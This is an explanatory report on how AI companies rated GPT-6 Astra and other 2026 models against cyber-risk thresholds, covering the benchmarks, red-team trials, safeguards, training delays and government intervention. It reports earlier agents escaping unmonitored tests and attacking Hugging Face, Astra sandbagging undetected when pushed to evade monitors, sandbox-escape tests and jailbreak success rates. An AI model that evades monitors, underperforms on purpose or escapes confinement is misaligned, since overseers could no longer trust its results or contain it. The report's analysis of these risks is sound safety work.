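Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google tested it further because its predecessor had passed the alert threshold, and found it better at hacking but still below the critical level (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas, *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*).

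The alert stayed on through several models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first to pass the alert threshold. It prompted additional testing, as it should, but people can't use an alert that stays on for so long to tell when a model is close to the critical level.

| Model | Date of verdict | Verdict on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
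| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical |

### The automated tests of Astra

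According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company saw the results in the few days leading up to its August announcement and reached its conclusion the night before. It based that conclusion on preliminary tests and expert opinion.

OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to assess High, a set of capture-the-flag exercises and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. Slater had reached a similar view of public tests by the end of 2025, calling them "totally saturated" and "useless". For Astra, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two of its own.

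**ExploitBench** contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, and has to build an exploit. It gets partial credit for progress and full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

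A model can get a perfect score without succeeding on every attempt, because it needs only one success in five attempts to get full credit for a flaw. A model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts will get full credit for a flaw about 99% of the time.

A bigger problem is contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test questions, the answers or closely related material. People had published these flaws, and probably some discussions or exploits too, before Astra's training ended. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different flaw from the following year that also worked on that version of the program, and got full credit for exploiting it.

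The result still matters, because the second flaw would be just as useful to a real attacker, and remembered exploits work against systems that nobody has updated. But the Critical threshold concerns zero-days, which nobody has published, so a model can't remember them from public reports. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of the ability that mattered most to the verdict.

OpenAI responded by building an updated version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. The updated test provides much better evidence than the original, though all 20 flaws are in one component of one browser.

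SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI found that the public grading software couldn't always identify which flaw a model had triggered, so even a perfect model would have lost marks. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check which flaw was responsible. This probably makes the scores more accurate, but it also makes them harder to compare with other companies' scores.

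**ExploitGym** is the test that Astra's predecessors were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. The updated version has 869 challenges and keeps the model offline. A model gets credit only if it runs code on the target and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed fewer tokens, especially for its shorter solutions.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. Given four tries at each of 262 tasks, Astra solved 260 (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 180 (68.7%). The programs are private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But the tasks come from only 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways, so they are less varied than tasks from 262 separate programs would be. Reverse engineering is also only one part of an attack, and defenders use it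 to study malware.

**Sandbox Bench** is OpenAI's own set of 22 challenges, based on the kinds of software it uses to confine and connect its models. Astra beat ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol beat one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, so Astra is unlikely to have remembered them. OpenAI points out that further layers of security surround this software, so beating a challenge does not by itself give a model a way out of the company's network. OpenAI built the test partly to learn which inner layers to strengthen.

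Together, the uncontaminated tests are good evidence that Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a large improvement over a High model may still fall short of Critical. To decide whether Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI needed to test it against the kind of software that the threshold describes.

### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's experts gave Astra widely used, hardened software and asked it to find unknown flaws and take control. They supplied the source code, working copies of the programs and common research tools. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents at its highest reasoning setting.

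In most AI-assisted security research, a person suggests where to look and stops the agent from wasting time on dead ends. OpenAI's rules did not allow this because the Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they couldn't offer ideas or influence the direction of its research.

In the browser trial, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, the version ordinary users install. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

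In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened system within 12 hours. OpenAI's September announcement describes several flaws used in combination, but its system card describes several discoveries and only one flaw in the final exploit. After the trials, Astra wrote reports and patches, and OpenAI informed the maintainers.

These are the most important results behind the verdict, because they involve real products, previously unknown flaws and almost no human help. They also required a lot of computing. If all 64 helper agents had worked throughout the 41-hour browser trial, the total would be about 2,600 agent-hours. Few criminals could pay for that today, though a state could, and the cost will probably fall.

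OpenAI describes two successes but gives no success rate. It mentions "several" trials on real targets but reports results for only the browser and the operating system. Success on two out of two targets would be much stronger evidence of Astra's hacking ability than success on two out of ten. OpenAI withheld the products' names and the technical details because some systems may still be unpatched, but it could have published the number of targets without putting those systems at risk.

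### Irregular's findings

Irregular tested Astra separately, without internet access, and OpenAI summarized Irregular's results in the system card. In the FrontierCyber suite, a model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database without logging in.

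But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the suite's "Elite" category. This is the best evidence against the Critical verdict, since the definition centres on hardened targets.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
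| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but Irregular saw no success of this kind. One possible explanation is that they define "hardened" differently. The browser in OpenAI's trial was the standard release, with the protections that every user gets. Irregular's "fully hardened" may require more than that.

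OpenAI and Irregular also gave Astra different resources. OpenAI gave it web access, dozens of helpers and more than a day. Irregular kept it offline, and the published summary gives no time limit or number of helpers. A model that needs 41 hours for a difficult target would fail if the testers stopped it after ten.

Chance may also have contributed to this result. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving each Elite challenge, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes a high success rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out an occasional success.

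CyScenarioBench tests long operations. Astra solved nine of its ten challenges at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High, had solved none seven months earlier. On Irregular's shorter "Atomic" challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but it evaded detection only 52% of the time.

Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. OpenAI's Critical definition does not mention cost, though cost greatly affects how many people can use an ability.

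### Whether Astra met the definition

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" and do so "without human intervention". OpenAI doesn't say outright which condition Astra met, but its September announcement paraphrases the first.

Astra clearly developed working zero-day exploits. It did so in both of OpenAI's trials and again in Irregular's tests.

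"All severity levels" probably means that the model's abilities must extend to the most severe flaws, since exploits for minor flaws cause little worry. Astra meets this part of the threshold, because flaws that give control of a computer through its browser, or access to a stranger's entire database, are about as severe as flaws get.

The "without human intervention" condition is nearly met. The experts noticed that Astra's first browser attack had worked only on a weaker copy of the browser, and they told it to try the official release. Astra might otherwise have stopped too early. But the experts only clarified the target and didn't suggest how to attack it, and an attacker who got the same disappointing result would presumably give the same instruction.

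The meaning of "critical systems" depends on which systems one counts. Browsers and operating systems could qualify because billions of people rely on them, and so could a major cloud database, since a flaw in one could affect thousands of companies. None of the published results involves industrial equipment.

The threshold is hard to apply because of the words "many" and "hardened". Browsers, phones, cloud databases and an operating system could reasonably count as "many". But Irregular found no success against fully hardened targets, so its results can't simply be added to OpenAI's when counting hardened systems. Without Irregular's results, the published evidence consists of two hardened products, which are too few to count as "many", and two zero-days in a component that lacks some of the protection of a full browser.

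OpenAI's paraphrase is also easier to satisfy than the definition, because it refers to "many well-protected systems" and leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical".

The second condition is that a model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a general goal. There is less evidence that Astra meets this condition. Its scores on CyScenarioBench show that it can carry out long operations, and it later solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, but a model can finish a simulated attack with familiar methods. The supply-chain attacks that Astra attempted in AISI's other tests were elaborate and unprompted, but human attackers have used the same strategy.

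The tests also provide little evidence about organisations with active defenders, a gap that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges in its own ranges. Astra's 52% on evasion suggests that a good security team would often catch it. On the published evidence, OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra met the second condition.

The verdict therefore depends on the first condition, and on a fairly generous reading of "many" and "hardened". It is probably still right, because a model that can break into a fully updated browser and a hardened operating system without guidance could very likely do the same to other products, given enough time. Caution also makes sense because a dangerous model with weak safeguards could do far more harm than a safer model with strong ones.

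OpenAI had already tightened its controls on 7 August, so the move from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" made less difference than it might seem and mostly clarified the company's position. OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid the rating, which made the release slower and more expensive. It also had some reason to welcome the rating, because calling a model "Critical" advertises its power. The verdict is easier to trust because OpenAI published Irregular's less favourable results.

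### Gemini 4 and Claude 5.2

The newest models from Google and Anthropic also score very well on cyber tests, but those scores can't be converted into a rating comparable with Astra's. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that Google's model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and that only vetted defenders could use it at first. OpenAI ran an older version of that benchmark, without its Linux tasks, and changed the grading, so a difference of a few points between the companies' scores would mean little.

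A rating should describe a model rather than a product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Testers who measured only Fable would learn how well the safeguards work but would miss much of what the model can do.

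*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, missing about 190, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, missing about 340. Like ExploitBench, this test uses flaws that are already public, so contamination could raise both models' scores.

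Reports from people who used the model to look for unknown flaws avoid that problem. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, found that Mythos 5.2 produced roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches of Firefox, although earlier models had already removed the easier bugs. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Anthropic published both accounts and had an obvious interest in choosing favourable ones.

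None of this leads to a decision that the model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. When Anthropic released the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, it wrote that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It reported those results separately from its judgements under the policy.

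## What a company does when a threshold is crossed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical. The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards until the remaining risk was acceptable, but did not forbid the release. OpenAI decided that it had met this requirement. Google and Anthropic have set themselves different requirements, and Anthropic's policy did not require some of the most expensive steps it took in 2026.

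### What OpenAI's framework requires

When a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI has to protect the weights during development, add safeguards against misuse before customers get the model, and add safeguards against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards against both misuse and misalignment while OpenAI is still developing it, even if the company never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

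OpenAI's staff make the case for release in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. To justify releasing a model that could cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will stop abusers before they do great damage, or that only trusted people have access.

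It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed the halt rule with Astra. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that by the time it did, it had decided which controls such a model needed. In its September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards must stop malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems and quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. But the announcement gives no pass mark, such as a minimum refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell how strict the Critical standard is.

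### Google's safety case and security level 2+

When a model reaches Google's critical level for cyber risk, Google requires a safety case before releasing it outside the company. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

For a model that can hack, the argument might be that attackers rarely get past its refusals, that monitoring cuts off most of those who do, and that the help they get before then adds little to what public models already offer. Each step needs its own evidence, such as results from testers who tried to break the safeguards. A reviewer who finds that monitoring takes two weeks to notice an abuser can reject the conclusion without disputing anything else. At Google, an internal governance body reviews the case and any important changes after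 release.

The requirement covers only external release. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from abusing a model. A model that attacks an outsider during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would come under Google's separate threshold for models that can evade oversight. Google periodically assesses the risk from models at that level, including from using them inside the company.

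Google also recommends how well developers should protect the weights from theft. It uses RAND's five-level scale, which runs from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or aren't after one particular target. Google's "level 2+" adds measures against dishonest employees and well-funded groups that don't work for a state. These include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, tests by people who imitate advanced hacking groups, and a security team on duty around the clock.

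Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, and security level 2+ is not designed to stop them from stealing it. Google doesn't recommend stronger security for such a model because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and because stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it, because a thief could use these models to build even more dangerous ones.

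Google's argument has some merit. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a thief gains an ability that everyone will soon have. But those months are most of the lead time defenders get, and a theft on the first day removes them. Moody's found that patching is slow, which also makes it hard to count on defenders adapting quickly. A state that stole a model would also probably keep the theft secret, so defenders wouldn't know they had to hurry.

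### Anthropic's reports and plans

Anthropic relies more on publishing its reasoning. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report covering all its released models and some internal ones. The report gives the evidence about the models' abilities and safeguards, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and send it to the board.

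Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. It also plans to keep records of all critical work on its models and use AI to search those records for security threats. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly.

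AI hacking ability is improving fast enough in 2026 that it can change a lot between two reports. The policy calls for an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but that analysis concerns chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests it. Under the policy alone, Anthropic could release a model that is much better at hacking without first assessing its cyber risk, though state and European law may require an assessment.

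| Company and level | During development and internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI Critical | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment; no further development until OpenAI has specified the standard | Safeguards that the company judges sufficient for the planned release |
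| Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Security level 2+ recommended | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Nothing specific to cyber | Nothing specific to cyber |

### When rivals take fewer precautions

A company that follows strict rules may achieve little if its rivals don't. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

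Google can accept weaker security than level 2+ if, for instance, its protection matches what other companies give similar models. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it defines "highly capable" in terms of automating AI research, so hacking ability alone doesn't trigger the promise.

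These exceptions already matter. If a comparable closed model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can send it to the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks. An honest customer who is refused loses time. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But if every company relaxes its rules until they are only slightly stricter than those of the least careful rival, that rival still sets the standard. OpenAI's conditions slow this process but don't prevent it.

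### The safeguards on Astra

From August, OpenAI tightened its controls on internal work with Astra, including by isolating test environments and restricting access to networks and tools. It encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, so a thief would need the key as well as the file. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

OpenAI also began to monitor every agent running on Astra, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning, and the security team can interrupt anything that looks dangerous. This addresses one of the failures of July, when agents escaped from tests that weren't being monitored. But monitoring works less well if the model's reasoning doesn't reveal its intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model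 could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. This matters little for a model that OpenAI has already rated Critical, but a later model with the same skill could hide how capable it is.

For customers, the first layer of protection is the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested these with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through.

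But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of getting through at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success would be almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that fails once will probably fail again, and one accepted request is far from a complete attack. Even so, refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

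OpenAI adds classifiers, separate programs that check for abuse. Suppose they catch nine in ten of the requests that the model wrongly accepts. The chance that a single attempt succeeds then falls to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success is about 8% in ten attempts and 57% in 100. The protection is weaker than this if a request that fools the model tends to fool the classifiers too. Because repeated attempts make success more likely, it also matters how soon OpenAI notices someone who keeps trying. For accounts that it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and monitors more of the user's activity. It has also become better at connecting a user's activity across conversations, which should help against attackers who split a job across several sessions.

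These safeguards slow down legitimate defenders, because their requests look so much like attackers' requests. Suppose 1,000 of every million cybersecurity requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. For every million requests, it would block 950 malicious ones and nearly 20,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but any filter has this problem when attackers are a small minority.

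OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. The monitoring can interrupt work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A company that leaves an agent checking its code overnight might find in the morning that the agent stopped after an hour.

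Defenders who need Astra's full hacking ability have to get special access. OpenAI gave this access first to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else could use the model with its safeguards 27 days after OpenAI first announced that the model might be Critical. Most organisations need much longer than that to prepare, so after the release the public's protection depended mainly on how well the safeguards worked.

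### Restricting who gets the model

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving the model only to selected defenders. To get its abilities, attackers would then have to steal the model, take over a defender's account, or wait for someone else to release a comparable model.

The wait puts a limit on what a company can gain by restricting a model. If it keeps the model restricted for R months and another developer publishes an equally capable one without effective safeguards after O months, the lead time is

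lead time = min(R, O)

For Mythos Preview, O was about five months, because GLM-5.3 reached similar ability around September. Keeping Mythos Preview restricted for a year would have added little for defenders. Restricting a newer model can still help while it is ahead of anything people can download, so a company that wants to preserve a lead has to restrict each new generation. The five months helped only to the extent that defenders used them, and Glasswing partners and Anthropic found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them.

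By November, Anthropic was offering the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for organisations it had approved. A small software company can use Fable for ordinary programming without applying, which it couldn't do with Mythos Preview. But anyone who defeats Fable's cyber safeguards may get much of what Mythos can do. When only approved customers can use a model, an attacker needs an account before they can look for a jailbreak.

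Vetting has its own weaknesses. Attackers already use illegally resold access to closed models, and an approved account is more valuable to them than an ordinary one. A developer also has to decide which applicants are genuine, and a security firm that breaks into its clients' networks to test their defenses may look much like a criminal gang.

A hospital may lose little by being left out, because it needs its suppliers' patches more than a tool for finding flaws. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software could use such a model directly, but they may have no organisation to apply through. If approval takes three months and open-weight models catch up in five, a defender who applies on the first day gets only two months' advantage over attackers.

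### The delays of November 2026

Restricting access does not slow the development of the next model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that companies might have to slow development as well, to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

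On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that, among other measures, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to make the weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident led to the decision (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026).

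Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The aim is to make sure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This decision is separate from the training delay, though some headlines treated the two as one.

The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

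People disagree about how much the training delay achieves. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

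The two claims are compatible because Amodei is describing how much ground Anthropic could lose to its rivals, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Lifland's estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and because rivals keep working. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor and delayed by six weeks, the next most capable model would arrive at most three weeks later, and the competitor would build it.

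Two or three days isn't long enough to replace an old control system or even test a patch. The delay may do more good by making room for security work. If better protection prevents a theft that would otherwise have happened on the first day, it saves months of lead time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The value of the six-week delay depends mostly on what those people accomplish, which outsiders can't yet judge.

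The training delay probably does defenders little harm. Open-source maintainers already had thousands of reported flaws waiting to be patched, so they needed other things more than a stronger model for finding flaws. The pause in general release could do more harm, because it keeps the newest models from defenders without special access, though Anthropic can still offer a new model to approved organisations. Investors were not alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

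The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the training delay if Anthropic repeats it with every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that repeating it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they concern AI progress in general. Hacking ability could follow a different schedule, but such a wait would give defenders more warning if progress in hacking depends on progress in AI research.

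Lifland would go much further and have companies pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree most about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks it will require many years of slowdown, longer than any lead the United States has over China.

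### The US government steps in

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

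Early access could help defenders if the government uses it to warn the owners of critical systems. A month is enough time to install an urgent patch or disconnect exposed equipment, though not to rebuild a network. The drawback for defenders is a modest delay of a few weeks in getting the model.

Withdrawing a model that people already use is more disruptive. For 19 days, customers who relied on Anthropic's two models for security work had to use something weaker. Attackers lost access too, but they could still use anything they had already learned or built with the models. A withdrawal therefore helps most in the first days after a release, before attackers have had time to use the model. It does little about stolen weights and nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

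It is also hard to predict when the government will step in. A company's framework at least describes, however loosely, which abilities call for stronger safeguards. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about its own testing framework in early November. Developers therefore can't easily work out which test results might lead to a withdrawal, and defenders can't tell which products they might lose.

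Amodei, whose company had lost two products this way, wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, through a well-defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Ortutay reports that his proposal would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he expects disputed judgement calls under any process, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

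## How thresholds are chosen and revised

OpenAI wrote the current wording of its Critical level more than a year before it had a model that might meet it. A company that sets a threshold that early has to guess which abilities will be dangerous and how much warning it will need. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all revised their original rules, and critics suspect that companies change a rule mainly when it is about to become a burden.

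### Finding what holds attackers back

The usual method is to start with a severe attack and work backwards to the ability the attackers lack. For example, a gang might want to encrypt a hospital group's records and demand a ransom. It can rent servers and buy stolen passwords, but none of its members can write an exploit for the software that protects the central network. Specialists call a stage like this a bottleneck. A model that writes the exploit would let the attack go ahead, so the threshold should describe that ability. An explanation of how ransomware works would do little for the gang, because its members already know that.

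Some attackers have the skill but not the time. If two experts need three weeks for each victim, they can attack about 17 a year, and a model that did the routine work could multiply that number. OpenAI's High level roughly covers both a lack of skill and a lack of time, because a model reaches it either by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws or by automating whole operations.

OpenAI first decides whether a kind of ability needs a threshold by asking whether it could plausibly lead to severe harm, whether testers can measure it, and whether the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as new if people couldn't have caused it at the same scale and cost with tools such as those of 2021. Ransomware existed in 2021, so cyberattacks meet this condition mostly because AI could make them cheaper and more numerous. Whether their harm is impossible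 to remedy is more debatable, since a company can restore encrypted files from a backup but can't undo the theft of files.

### Google DeepMind's seven kinds of attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe how Google DeepMind looks for bottlenecks. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of major past incidents. From these they chose seven kinds of attack, looking for ones that are common, do serious damage and stand to benefit from AI:

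- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept messages
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a page that other people visit
- zero-day attacks

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers used detailed timelines of real breaches from Google's security firm Mandiant. They also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage of some past attacks. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

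Rodriguez and colleagues compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and Google would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks. If the basket is 80% phishing and 20% zero-day attacks, a new model that halves the cost of phishing and cuts the cost of zero-day attacks by 90% would reduce the basket's cost to 42% of what it was. With the weights reversed, the cost would fall to 18%. Google's benchmark weights attack techniques by how common they are, which could hide a large change in the cost of a rare but very damaging kind of attack.

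Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bottlenecks, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model could run up to 30 commands on each challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a plan that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

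Their results also suggested that tests had been too narrow. Most cyber tests focused on exploiting flaws, but the model was best at staying hidden, which had been studied less. A company that tested only exploitation might have missed the first kind of help that attackers got.

Eight months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in what appears to be the same set. It had far more attempts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the challenges were clearly no longer hard. The study is useful for deciding which skills to test, but it doesn't establish how large a fall in attackers' costs would be too large, which is what setting a threshold requires.

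### From a limit on harm to a level of ability

A company could set a threshold by starting from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. In principle, it could do this with the formula from Anterola and colleagues, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack.

The gang in the earlier example had a 10% chance of writing the exploit and a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five other stages. If 200 such gangs each attempt one attack a year, and each success does $50 million in damage, the expected damage is about $590 million a year. A developer unwilling to add more than $500 million a year to that should set its threshold at the point where its model raises the chance of writing the exploit from 10% to about 18%.

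Nobody knows how many gangs there are, though. If there are 600, the threshold falls to about 13%, and if there are 67, it rises to about 35%. A model that gave gangs a 25% chance of writing the exploit would be well over the threshold with 600 gangs and well under it with 67. The calculation is much too uncertain to settle a close case, but it is still worth doing because the company has to state its assumptions and can see which of them matter most.

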